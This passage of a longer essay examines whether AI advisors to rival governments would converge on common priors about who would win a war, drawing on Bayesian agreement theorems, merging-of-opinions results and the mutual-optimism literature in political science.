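If you learned that your firm belief in singing fleas came from an experimenter who had altered your brain, you would have good reason to drop it. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, generalizes from such cases to an argument for common priors. The argument requires only that a reasoner's prior be consistent with the reasoner's beliefs about where priors come from. It does not assume that only one prior is rational.

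Hanson imagines the reasoner at an earlier point, before it knows which prior it will have. Its pre-prior assigns probabilities both to facts about the world and to the priors that it and others might receive. Hanson's condition, called pre-rationality, requires the reasoner's actual prior to match what its pre-prior implies once it learns who received which prior. Let q be the pre-prior of A's advisor, and let W be the event that the air-defence system works. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2, the condition gives

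q(W | A's advisor has 0.8, B's has 0.2) = 0.8.

It must also hold if training had happened to give the two advisors each other's priors:

q(W | A's advisor has 0.2, B's has 0.8) = 0.2.

Suppose A's advisor thinks such a swap would be unrelated to whether the system works. Then the two left-hand sides are equal, but the right-hand sides are not. To keep its 0.8, the advisor must believe that its own training tended to produce a high figure only where the system was more likely to work. It must also believe that B's training had no such link to the truth, except to the extent that B's prior varied with A's.

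Hanson's main example is two astronomers who have the same data but different priors about whether the universe is infinite. They cannot attribute the difference to genes for optimism and pessimism, because siblings inherit such genes by chance, regardless of the size of the universe. Each astronomer would instead have to claim a special connection between the universe and his own upbringing.

How this applies to two AI advisors depends on why their priors differ. Some of the difference may come from the random numbers each network started from. An advisor's makers could test this, as no one could with a person, by training it again a hundred times with different random numbers. If the resulting systems gave the air-defence system chances ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, the advisor would have little reason to favour the figure it happened to get. A's advisor can reasonably give weight to documents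 that only A's makers had, because they are information. Choices its makers made for other reasons are more suspect. A's contractors may have rewarded confident predictions of victory because generals liked them, and an advisor that knew this should distrust its own optimism whatever its rival thought. But if A's makers chose their methods by testing them on thousands of past events and B's makers did not, A's advisor has good reason to prefer its own prior.

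Knowing where their priors came from should therefore move the advisors closer together, to the extent that the difference between their priors is arbitrary. They might not have to move far to make a deal possible. In the air-defence example, A's chance of winning is 0.3 plus half the chance that the system works. If the advisors' estimates that the system works moved from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.65 and 0.35, their estimates of A's chance of winning would be 0.625 and 0.475. That gap of 0.15 is smaller than the combined costs of war of 0.2, so there would be room for a deal.

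However, Hanson's condition exposes an inconsistency without determining how to repair it. An advisor could change its prior, or it could revise its view of its origins and decide that its makers were better than their rivals. It also has to judge which training methods lead to the truth using only its present beliefs. And each advisor would need to know how the other was trained, which governments would probably keep secret. The forum post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* summarises the condition as treating the details of one's creation like an update, and describes it as worth careful thought but not clearly right. Few people have tested it. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, written twelve years after his paper on the condition was published, Hanson counted eight rejections before publication and 17 citations since.

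### Why reason might permit several priors

Economists readily accept that people want different things. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why they don't treat probabilities as equally personal. In the standard theory of rational choice, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, one can infer from them both what the person wants and how likely the person thinks each event is. Savage's axioms don't require two people to have the same wants or the same probabilities.

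The argument for convergence supposes that makers can train equally capable AI advisors to have different loyalties. If so, training might also give them different priors, which is awkward for anyone who expects the advisors to share one. But events reveal bad forecasts in a way that they do not reveal unusual aims, so a maker who wants a useful advisor has a reason to correct a bad prior.

Philosophers discuss the same issue when they debate the Uniqueness Thesis, the thesis that a body of evidence permits at most one fully rational attitude toward a claim. Permissivists hold that it can permit several. Disagreement among scientists and jurors seems to support permissivism, because scientists can debate a theory for decades, and jurors can argue through a long trial, without coming to agree, and we do not usually call them irrational. If their opinions are common knowledge among them and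 they still disagree, Aumann's theorem seems to imply that they do not share a prior.

Lederman resists that conclusion in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. He constructs cases in which people share a prior, update correctly on true information and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, yet still disagree. This can happen when it is not common knowledge which prior they share. Such cases defend the Uniqueness Thesis against the argument about scientists and jurors, but they also show that the argument for convergence requires common knowledge of the shared prior. Two secret AI systems might have the same prior, and each might still suspect that the other had started with a different one.

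One could also reply that the scientists and jurors are not fully rational. Lederman sets this reply aside because a standard that the best human inquirers fail would have little application to people. That drawback matters much less for superintelligent advisors, so human disagreement is weak evidence that the advisors could differ without error. Lederman also describes a more moderate view, on which people with similar training share priors about their own subject and perhaps about nothing else. Two AI systems that learned about war from much the same books might likewise share priors about war.

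Unlike a lottery, a war has an outcome that depends on what both sides decide, and their decisions depend on what they expect. To forecast B's moves, A's advisor needs to know what B's advisor believes, and its own method for choosing priors will give the wrong answer if B's advisor uses a different one. Hédoin concludes that rational reflection fixes a single prior about social events only if everyone already accepts the same way of choosing one. He thinks it plausible that common priors come from belonging to a community, and cites Herbert Gintis's view that they are products of a common culture. Two governments could agree to build their advisors to one published standard, but the shared prior would then come from that agreement rather than from the advisors' intelligence.

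Harsanyi's criteria also leave room for choice. An advisor that divides the outcomes of a war into victory and defeat for A, and treats them as equally likely, gives A a 1/2 chance of winning. If it adds stalemate as a third equally likely outcome, A's chance is 1/3. Simplicity has a similar problem. In a scheme that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, a hypothesis gets a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. That length, and therefore the weight, depends on the programming language.

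Suppose the two advisors are comparing two hypotheses, that drones will decide the next war and that artillery will. In A's advisor's language, the drone hypothesis takes 10 bits to describe and the artillery hypothesis takes 12. In B's advisor's language, the lengths are reversed. This two-bit difference alone leads A's advisor to favour drones by 2² to 1, a probability of 0.8, while B's advisor gives them a probability of 0.2.

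A fixed program can translate one general-purpose language into another, so a hypothesis's shortest description in one language can be longer than its shortest description in the other by at most the length of the translator. But even a 100-bit translator allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Each advisor could calculate the other's prior exactly and still not learn which language was the right one for measuring simplicity. The designs of neural networks make some patterns easier to learn than others, which has much the same effect as choosing a language, although the networks do not choose hypotheses by measuring programs.

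### Rival theories of how war works

Political scientists have also debated a version of this question. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) treat a war as a random walk, in which each battle brings one side or the other closer to defeat while the two governments bargain. The governments have different priors about who would win if they fought to a finish, which Smith and Stam attribute to different beliefs about how the world works rather than to secret information.

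If a war is modeled as a random walk, a small disagreement about battles can become a large one about the war. Suppose the war ends when one side is three battles ahead. If A has an even chance in each battle, it has an even chance in the war. If its chance in each battle is 0.6, its chance of winning the war is 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 0.77. Two advisors whose theories of combat put A's chance in each battle at 0.5 and 0.6 would therefore differ by about 0.27 on its chance of winning the war, which is enough to prevent a settlement when the combined costs are 0.2. In this model, a new dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, as one would expect if fighting gradually discredits mistaken theories.

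Smith and Stam dropped the common prior because they understood it to mean that two countries observing the same events must reach the same beliefs, and real countries do not. Fey and Ramsay answered with the six-state war as a counterexample. They count a country's theory of war as part of its information, because it comes from education, culture and experience. They grant that models with different priors are mathematically sound, but ask what those priors represent if they don't come from any of these sources. They argue that explaining war by different priors is like saying that nations fight because they like to. A theorist who assumes a common prior has to explain why beliefs diverged before the war and why they later came together.

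Smith and Stam's reply, *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006), kept the different priors. They argued that modelling disagreement this way was useful for studying how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their differences in the course of a war. Part of the dispute is about what a good explanation should take for granted. Hédoin, writing about economics in general, notes that theorists routinely assume different preferences without explaining them, and that assuming different probabilities is no more arbitrary. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which studies what can still be proved without a common prior, argues that assuming different priors does not let a theorist explain just anything.

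Fey and Ramsay's question is hard to answer for human governments because almost everything that shapes a general's view of war looks like some kind of experience. For AI advisors, part of the answer is the network's design and training method. The charge of circularity is also weaker for AI advisors, since it applies when the only sign that two governments had different priors is that they went to war. Engineers could record the difference between two advisors' priors before any crisis, then check whether large differences preceded failed negotiations. Fey and Ramsay would still be right about any part of the difference that came from training on different texts.

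### Agreement on shared information only

A common prior covers every possible state of the world, but agreement about one war may need much less. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) prove a version of Aumann's theorem without a common prior. They describe each reasoner by its conditional probabilities, meaning what it would believe if it learned one thing or another. Instead of a common prior, they assume local consistency, which means that two reasoners must assign the same probabilities given only the most specific information that includes the true state and that both could have received. The reasoners may differ about everything else.

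A modified version of one of their examples shows how little the priors need to have in common. In two of four possible states, drones decide the war, and each side wins in one. In the other two, artillery decides it and B wins. A's advisor starts out certain that drones will be decisive and puts A's chance of winning at 1/2. B's advisor starts out certain that artillery will be decisive and puts A's chance at 0. Then both learn that drones will decide the war. B's advisor had given this a probability of zero, so it cannot use ordinary Bayesian updating, but its conditional probabilities already specify what it would think. If they make the two drone states equally likely, both advisors now put A's chance at 1/2. Local consistency held even before the discovery, because it concerns what each advisor would believe given that information, not what each believed at the start.

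When the two estimates are common knowledge in the usual sense, local consistency is enough to make them equal. Yang and Brandenburger mainly study common certainty, a weaker condition in which each reasoner gives probability 1 to something that might be false. To show that the estimates are equal under this condition, they also assume that each reasoner is certain of its own probabilities and treats anything it is certain of as part of its information.

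They also show what can go wrong without the last of these. Two people share a prior and are both wrongly certain that one particular state is the true one. Their prior gave the other states zero probability, so it doesn't limit what they believe next. One becomes certain that some event has happened and the other that it hasn't, and their disagreement is common certainty. A war that began with something both advisors had ruled out could leave them in this position, although a careful advisor would avoid giving zero probability to anything possible.

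For rival advisors, local consistency roughly means giving the same odds on the war when they rely only on what is common knowledge between them. They could still disagree about past wars or future technology, as long as this did not affect the odds. Local consistency is easier to satisfy than a common prior, but ability does not guarantee it, because advisors with different theories of war could give different odds from the same public facts about both armies. The governments could test for it by giving both advisors one agreed file and comparing their answers before either saw any secrets. Each government would have to trust that the other had not coached its advisor for the test.

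## Whether evidence would bring different priors together

Advisors with different priors may still reach the same estimate if they see enough of the same evidence. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under one condition, they will. Unlike Aumann's theorem, theirs applies to people with different priors who see the same evidence. For two governments in a crisis, it also matters how much evidence the advisors would need and whether they would interpret it the same way.

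### What the merging theorem guarantees

Suppose the two advisors watch the same endless series of events and update by Bayes's rule. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out a theorem for this case. If B's advisor gives a nonzero probability to everything A's advisor thinks possible, A's advisor can be certain that, as they see more events, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink to zero. Both advisors can be certain of this only if neither rules out anything the other thinks possible.

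The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two advisors assigned to the events seen so far. If their forecasts kept differing, new events would keep being more likely under one forecast than the other, and the ratio would keep changing. Under the theorem's condition, the ratio settles at a finite value above zero, so the forecasts must converge.

Without the condition, evidence may never bring the advisors' forecasts together. If one advisor is certain that attackers win 30 per cent of wars and the other is certain that they win 75 per cent, their forecasts for the next war stay 45 percentage points apart however many wars they observe. Ruling out only some rates can have a similar effect. Suppose one advisor considers every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, while the other considers every rate up to 50 per cent equally likely and rules out anything higher. If attackers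 win 70 per cent of the time, the first advisor's estimate approaches 70 per cent as evidence accumulates, but the second's never exceeds 50 per cent.

The condition is not very demanding, because a well-designed advisor would avoid ruling things out. The larger problem is that the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The expected difference between the two advisors can even grow at first, as it does in a five-state example in a QuantEcon lecture. The lecture also simulates two people whose first estimates of a coin's chance of heads are 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but their probabilities for some event in the endless run of future tosses still differ by 0.23. Governments negotiating over one war need only the easier kind of agreement, on the next outcome rather than on every future event.

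### How many wars it would take

Suppose A is considering an attack on B, and both advisors estimate A's chance of winning from how often attackers win comparable wars. A's advisor starts with a prior that statisticians write as Beta(8, 2). It amounts to having already seen ten wars, of which attackers won eight, so the advisor's first estimate is 0.8. B's advisor starts with Beta(2, 8), as if attackers had won two wars out of ten, and its first estimate is 0.2. After n more wars, of which attackers win k, the two estimates are

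(8 + k) / (10 + n) and (2 + k) / (10 + n),

so the gap between them is 6 / (10 + n). It depends only on how many wars the advisors have watched, and not on who won them. The estimates in the table assume that attackers win half.

| Comparable wars seen | A's advisor's estimate | B's advisor's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
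| 50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 110 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 |

If war would cost each side 0.1, seeing twenty wars is just enough to make a deal possible, because A's minimum demand and B's maximum concession are then both 0.5. For a limited war that would cost each side 0.02, the advisors need to see 140. If they held their priors as firmly as if they had already seen a hundred wars instead of ten, they would need to see 200 more wars, rather than 20, to narrow the gap to 0.2.

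The Correlates of War project, whose list political scientists commonly use, counts fewer than a hundred wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Even if all of them were comparable to the war in question, they would leave a gap of more than 0.05 between the advisors. Most are not. Many were fought with cavalry and muzzle-loading guns, and none was fought between powers with superintelligent advisors. If a typical past war gave the advisors a tenth as much information as a comparable one would, a hundred of them would reduce the gap only to 0.3.

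Both advisors would also have read about these wars during training. If they still differed by 0.6 afterwards, rereading about the same campaigns could not reduce the difference, because they would already have taken that evidence into account. Only new evidence could reduce it, and at the historical rate, twenty new wars would take about forty years.

This count is too pessimistic in one respect, because a war produces much more evidence than who won. An advisor watching a foreign war could forecast which towns would fall, how many aircraft each side would lose and how long its ammunition would last, and find out within weeks whether it was right. Thousands of such results could discredit a bad theory of combat long before twenty wars had ended. But the advisors would also have to agree on what success at these smaller forecasts implies about who wins.

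### Evidence that two advisors read differently

In the Beta example, both advisors know exactly what to infer from each war about the next. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) drop this assumption in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* and show that two Bayesians who are only slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence can still disagree widely after seeing an unlimited amount of it.

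Their argument applies to A's air-defence system. Suppose A's advisor initially gives the system a 2/3 chance of working and B's advisor gives it 1/3. Both will watch the same thousands of public trials. A's advisor expects a working system to pass 79 to 81 per cent of them and a faulty one 19 to 21 per cent. B's advisor expects 74 to 76 per cent from a working system and 24 to 26 per cent from a faulty one. Each also allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the trials are uninformative, in which case any pass rate is equally likely whether or not the system works.

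The pass rate settles at 80 per cent. A's advisor considers this about 50,000 times as likely with a working system as with a faulty one, so it becomes almost certain that the system works. B's advisor had expected about 75 per cent from a working system. It can explain a steady 80 per cent only if the trials are uninformative, so it returns to its prior of 1/3 that the system works. The gap between their estimates has grown from 1/3 to 2/3. Since a working system raises A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8, their estimates of that chance now differ by 1/3, which is too much for a deal when the combined costs of war are 0.2. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, with these priors, the advisors' estimates of the probability that the system works end up at least 1/3 apart wherever the pass rate settles.

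Before the trials begin, each advisor is nearly certain that it will learn the truth and that its rival will not. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because after the trials both advisors expect about 80 per cent of future trials to succeed, so their forecasts of the trials have merged. They still disagree about whether a system that passes trials would work in a war, and no number of trials can help settle that if the trials themselves are in doubt.

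Doubts of this kind are often reasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest a faulty instrument or unusual local geology. A careful analyst always assigns some probability to such explanations, and two careful analysts may divide it among them differently.

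The result shows only that agreement can fail, and it holds for some ways of being slightly unsure but not for others. In the case worked out in most detail, disagreement persists when the probability given to surprising pass rates falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not when it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. When the uncertainty is small, the two people's estimates also come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. For a crisis lasting weeks, that period of closeness may be the one that matters. Two advisors that could explain to each other why they expected 80 and 75 per cent might also resolve the difference without more trials.

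The advisors may also see the same evidence, interpret it correctly, and move their probabilities in opposite directions. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, describes a case that is easy to adapt to war. Suppose new weapons favour either the side that strikes first or the side that waits. A's advisor gives a probability of 0.9 that they favour striking first, and B's advisor gives 0.1. Circumstances outside either government's control will decide which side can strike first, and both advisors treat this as a fair coin toss. A wins if it strikes first and the weapons favour striking first, or if it waits and they favour waiting.

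A's advisor and B's advisor could both put A's chance of winning at 1/2, then disagree when they learn that A will be able to strike first. A's advisor might move to 0.9 and B's to 0.1, because they had held opposite views all along about whether striking first helps. In general, as Nielsen and Stewart show, evidence moves two estimates further apart when the advisor with the higher estimate thinks the evidence is more likely if A is going to win than if A is going to lose, and the advisor with the lower estimate thinks the reverse. Their paper also replaces Blackwell and Dubins's condition with a weaker one, under which a person can be certain only that the two sides will either reach consensus or polarize.

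*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) summarizes a related model in which people agree about how reliable the evidence is and how their beliefs are connected. As evidence comes in, their overall views become more alike, but their probabilities for the claim they care about can still move apart. So two advisors could come to agree on most military questions while their estimates of who would win grow further apart.

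### How predictable wars are

Past conflicts seem to contain more usable information about future ones than the usual measure of relative power suggests, so watching more of them could help correct the advisors' priors. That measure, the capability ratio, is one side's share of the two sides' combined military and industrial resources. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that it predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes barely better than guessing. When they trained machine-learning models on the same underlying data, the resulting scores were an order of magnitude better.

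So the data held much more information than the standard formula extracted, and better methods recovered some of it. That favours convergence, since two very capable advisors working from the same records would presumably both find the patterns in them. But predictions an order of magnitude better than those of a formula that barely beats chance may still not be very good. Militarized disputes also include threats and shows of force, which are much more common than wars and do not always involve fighting.

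Some of what remains may be unpredictable in principle. In a RAND Corporation report, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) studied a simple computer model of a battle in which commanders call for reinforcements depending on how the fighting is going. They found that giving one side more forces could make its result worse. For example, an extra unit might hold a line just long enough to delay the call for reinforcements, which then arrive too late. The model's behaviour was chaotic in the mathematical sense, and they showed that larger and more complex models could behave this way too.

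The journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), notes that few modellers claim to predict battles outright, but many claim to predict which of two forces would do better. Even that claim requires that adding strength to a force never makes its result worse.

Two advisors can agree on the odds of a battle even if its outcome is unpredictable, just as people who can't predict the roll of a fair die agree that a six has a one-in-six chance. If a battle is chaotic, an advisor can run its model thousands of times with slightly different starting positions and report how often each side wins. Two advisors with the same model and the same uncertainty about the starting positions would get about the same results.

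A larger role for chance can even make a deal easier, because whatever the advisors disagree about then matters less to the outcome. Suppose luck mattered more, so that A's chance of winning was 0.6 with a working air-defence system and 0.4 with a faulty one, instead of 0.8 and 0.3. If one advisor gave the system a 0.8 chance of working and the other gave it 0.2, their estimates of A's chance of winning would differ by 0.12 instead of 0.3, well within combined costs of 0.2.

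The advisors do have to agree on how chance enters. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, showed that adding randomness to a combat model can change its results substantially, depending on how much the modeller adds and where. One advisor might treat the timing of reinforcements as random and another the accuracy of artillery, and they would then give different odds even though both considered the outcome uncertain.

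### Replacing the common prior

Computer scientists have tried to base agreement on track records instead of priors. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* describes a doctor and an AI model that see different information about each new patient, take turns predicting the outcome, and then observe what happens. Neither needs a prior, but their predictions have to be calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. This must also hold separately within each group of patients who last received the same prediction from the other party.

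To see why this forces agreement, take the cases in which B's advisor predicts 0.4 and A's advisor then predicts 0.7. If A's advisor is calibrated on those cases, the event happens in 70 per cent of them, so the average squared error of its prediction is 0.3², or 0.09, lower than that of B's. Every large disagreement reduces the error like this, and because the error can't fall below zero, large disagreements can't go on for long. In all but a fraction δ of the cases, the parties agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, which matches Aaronson's bound for people with a common prior. In those cases, the final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones.

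Calibration takes many cases to establish, however. If both advisors round their estimates to the nearest tenth, there are 121 possible pairs of estimates. Checking the success rate for each pair to within about 0.1 would take around 25 results, or some 3,000 across all pairs for each round of the conversation. The paper uses a weaker measure of calibration that needs less data, but a few dozen wars would still be far too few.

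The advisors could instead build up their records on elections, harvests, border clashes and foreign battles, and then apply the method to war. But with δ at 0.05, the guarantee allows the advisors to fail to agree on one question in twenty, and those could include every question about who would win a war between their own governments. The paper extends the guarantee to one conversation about one case, but only for two Bayesians who share a prior.

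Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives bounds for agents that start from different priors. For two agents and one question with D possible states of the world, the number of messages they need is at most of order

D + 1 / (ε²δ²).

Unlike Aaronson's bound, this one depends heavily on the number of states, D, which doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact that might be relevant. Fifty such facts give about 10^15 states, and a serious description of two armed forces would include far more. This result also assumes agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi finds further exponential slowdowns when computing power is limited and messages are noisy.

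The proof includes a step in which the agents find a common prior, however far apart they began. If two advisors have seen the same evidence and differ only in their priors, they cannot reach agreement through messages alone, so at least one has to adopt a new prior. A person and a robot trying to work together have a reason to find a common prior, but a government would want to know why its advisor had adopted a prior closer to the enemy's.

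### Forecasts that nobody can score

An estimate of who would win a war is a forecast of what would happen if the war were fought. If the governments settle instead, nobody learns whether the estimate was right, so the more wars the advisors help prevent, the less evidence there is to correct their estimates.

Wars are also an unrepresentative sample of crises. The bargaining argument implies that they tend to happen when the two sides' estimates were far apart or something else prevented a deal. An advisor might be well calibrated on those wars but badly wrong about who would have won if the crises that ended peacefully had led to war.

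Acemoglu and colleagues point to a similar finding in game theory. Players who never reach a certain situation never see what would happen in it, so they can keep different beliefs about it however long they play. Two nuclear powers that have avoided war for decades are in this position. Their advisors could share every observation from those decades and still disagree about who would win a war.

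Economists have looked for ways to reward honest forecasts when the outcome never becomes known. A self-resolving prediction market pays forecasters according to other people's later forecasts instead of the outcome. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such a market gives people a reason to be truthful only if they have a common prior, which the advisors may lack.

### Simulated wars

If there are too few real wars to learn from, the advisors might simulate some. A computer could run a million wars between A and B overnight, and by the formula above, the advisors would then agree almost exactly on how often A wins in the simulator. They could still disagree about whether the simulator resembles a real war.

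Suppose A wins 60 per cent of the simulated wars. Both advisors think the simulator is right with probability w, and if it is wrong, they keep their original estimates of 0.8 and 0.2. The gap between their new estimates is 0.6 × (1 − w), so w must be at least 2/3 to reduce it to 0.2 and about 0.92 to reduce it to 0.05. The gap may be larger if one advisor trusts the simulator less than the other does. If w is 0.9 for both, the gap is 0.06, but if it is 0.9 for A's advisor and 0.5 for B's, their estimates are 0.62 and 0.40, a gap of 0.22.

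Military simulators have not always deserved this much trust. Davis and Blumenthal, who had helped build combat models, wrote in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991) that the US Defense Department was becoming critically dependent on such models but had seldom tested them properly. They recommended using models to explore possibilities and organize knowledge, including knowledge of what is uncertain, rather than to produce answers.

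The 1991 Gulf War supported their criticism. According to The Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat, the political scientist John Mearsheimer forecast the war's outcome with unusual accuracy, while the department's quantitative models did relatively poorly. Mearsheimer correctly judged how much better the Coalition's troops were than Iraq's, but he did not foresee the long air campaign. One accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind it, whether the forecaster is a person or an AI advisor.

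Superintelligent advisors would presumably build much better simulators than those of 1991. They could also test many of a simulator's parts without a war, by firing missiles at targets, trying radars against aircraft, and running exercises to see how fast a division can move. Two governments that accepted the same tests would have fewer parts to argue about.

The hardest part to test is how each side would make decisions once the fighting started. In the RAND model, the commanders' decisions about reinforcements made the battle chaotic. There is no historical record of superintelligent commanders fighting each other, but unlike with human generals, governments could copy them and have them fight the same simulated war thousands of times. The results would count as shared evidence only if each government handed over a working copy of its commander or let one run where the other side could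 watch.

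## Whether readiness to fight would reveal the disagreement

Rival governments may refuse to exchange estimates or share simulators, but each can still see whether the other is prepared to fight. A government that will not back down has presumably received a favorable estimate from its advisor. If the other side's advisor takes this into account, the disagreement might shrink without the advisors communicating. Since 2007, political scientists have disputed whether this would be enough to prevent war.

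### The dice game

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), introduce the idea with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own result. Each then says whether they want to play, and they play only if both agree. The player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and a tie is worth nothing. Each player also loses a small amount, less than 1/6, by playing. If either declines, nobody gains or loses.

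Suppose Alice has rolled a 4 and thinks only about her own die. She would beat a 1, 2 or 3, tie with a 4, and lose to a 5 or 6. Her expected winnings are 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6, which is more than the cost of playing, so she wants to play. She would also play with a 5 or 6, but not with a 3 or lower. If Bob thinks the same way, they play whenever both have rolled at least a 4.

But Alice's answer matters only if Bob agrees to play, and his agreement tells her something about his roll.

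1. Bob will not agree with a 3 or lower. Against a 4, 5 or 6, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should decline with a 4. So should Bob.
2. Both now agree only with a 5 or 6. Against those numbers a 5 can at best tie, so both should decline with a 5.
3. That leaves only a 6. If both agree, both must have a 6, and they will tie and pay the cost. They should therefore decline even with a 6.

So they never play. If both have rolled a 5, each at first sees four chances in six of winning and one in six of losing. This mutual optimism disappears when each considers that the other also wants to play. Fey and Ramsay suggest replacing the dice with private reports on the quality of each side's troops or the reliability of its allies.

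### A theorem against war by mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay then prove that, under five general assumptions, war never happens in equilibrium, meaning when each country's strategy is the best reply to the other's. First, the two countries share a prior and reason correctly from their private information. Second, war is costly. Third, war happens only if both countries stand firm. Fourth, either country can instead choose a settlement that divides the whole prize, on terms that can depend on the true state of the world but not on which country asked for it. Fifth, when war is about to happen, both countries' willingness to fight is common knowledge.

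The proof uses the same kind of averaging as Aumann's. It starts with the set of all states in which the countries would fight. Since both know when war is coming, this set consists of whole groups from A's information partition and also of whole groups from B's. A expects at least as much from war as from the settlement in each of its groups, and therefore on average over the whole set. The same is true of B. But their shares in the settlement add up to 1, while their expected returns from war add up to 1 minus the costs. At least one country must therefore expect less from war than from the settlement on average, which is a contradiction.

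Aumann's theorem requires the advisors' estimates to be common knowledge. Here it is enough for the decision to fight to be common knowledge, so nobody has to announce an estimate or believe a rival's.

In the war with six possible states, A put its own chance of winning at 1/2, B put A's chance at 1/3, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.05. Suppose the settlement gives A 0.40 and B 0.60. War seems to be worth 0.45 to A and about 0.62 to B, so both would stand firm. But B's choice matters only if A stands firm, and A would not do so in state 5, where it is sure to lose. B can therefore assume A is standing firm and rule out state 5, which lowers B's estimate of its chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/2. War is then worth only 0.45 to B, so B prefers to settle.

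Economists had already proved similar results about trade. Under their no-trade theorems, two people cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from trading a risky asset. An investor offered shares at an attractive price should wonder what the seller knows. Fey and Ramsay extend this to a case where the alternative to the gamble is also uncertain, since both countries may be unsure exactly what a settlement would bring.

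This is encouraging for superintelligent advisors because they could follow the whole chain of reasoning about what the enemy's willingness to fight implies about its information, while human leaders might not. The theorem still holds under some kinds of bad reasoning, such as when leaders ignore unwelcome news in some situations, or learn from an alarm when it sounds but infer nothing when it doesn't. It can fail if a leader rules out the true state of the world.

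It can also fail if the advisors have different priors. Fey and Ramsay show that a model of rational countries with different priors is mathematically equivalent to one in which countries share a prior but process information badly, and some kinds of bad processing allow war. An advisor learns nothing from its rival's readiness to fight if that readiness reflects a different prior rather than private information.

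### Peace that one side can impose

In the six-state war, B avoided fighting by choosing the settlement. That settlement gave A only 0.40, and A still thought war was worth 0.45, so A would rather have fought. But A had no option to fight in the model.

This is the main objection that Slantchev and Tarar raise in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). In one of their examples, neither country has private information. Each has an even chance of winning, and war would cost each 1/4 of the prize, so war is worth 1/4 to each. The settlement gives one country 4/5 and the other 1/5. The second country would do better by fighting, but it has to accept its fifth if the first chooses to negotiate. War is therefore impossible in this example for reasons unrelated to what either country believes.

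Real governments usually cannot impose peace by declining to fight. In their *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”* (2010), Slantchev and Tarar remark that if governments could do this, the United States could have won the second phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents. A country that wants to avoid war normally has to offer terms that its opponent likes at least as much as fighting.

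Fey and Ramsay made the assumption deliberately, because many things can cause war and they wanted a setting in which it would happen only if both sides were optimistic. In their example of a setting without it, a country that stands firm takes the whole prize from one that negotiates, so both stand firm and fight even though they agree exactly about the odds.

But the theorem depends on the terms staying the same whoever backs down. Slantchev and Tarar show that an arbitrarily small reward for standing firm can make war possible again. Suppose B gains an extra 0.02 if it stands firm and A backs down, but loses 0.2 if A turns out to prefer war. B does better on average by standing firm as long as the chance that A prefers war is below 0.02/(0.02 + 0.2), or about 9 per cent. B's advisor might correctly put the chance at 5 per cent and recommend standing firm, and one in twenty such crises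 would end in war.

Slantchev and Tarar also doubt that readiness to fight reveals as much as readiness to trade. A trader with good private information wants to hide it, because otherwise nobody will trade. Someone with bad information has no reason to pretend to want the trade, so willingness to trade is a sincere sign of good information. In a crisis, a strong country wants its rival to know that it is strong, and a weak one wants to look strong too, so both will mobilize and make threats. In *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, Ekmekci and Zhang (2023) study negotiators who can threaten to force a resolution through a court, an arbitrator or a war. Those with strong claims issue an ultimatum whenever they can, and those with weak claims sometimes bluff with one.

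A threat is therefore informative only to the extent that a weak country would be afraid to make it. Knowing this would not let superintelligent advisors tell a bluff from a sincere threat.

### When either side can attack

If one country can start a war without the other's consent, the dice-game reasoning can be reversed. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, point out that a country's own choice matters only if its rival has chosen peace, since otherwise the rival will attack anyway. Each country should therefore ask what the rival's choice of peace would reveal.

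In a simplified version of their example, each country has a one-in-three chance of having a secret vulnerability. A sound country beats a vulnerable one 65 per cent of the time, and all other wars are even. The prize is worth 1. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and peace gives each side half the prize. A sound country that doesn't know whether its rival is vulnerable puts its chance of winning at 55 per cent. War is therefore worth 0.45 to it, so it prefers the 0.5 it gets from peace.

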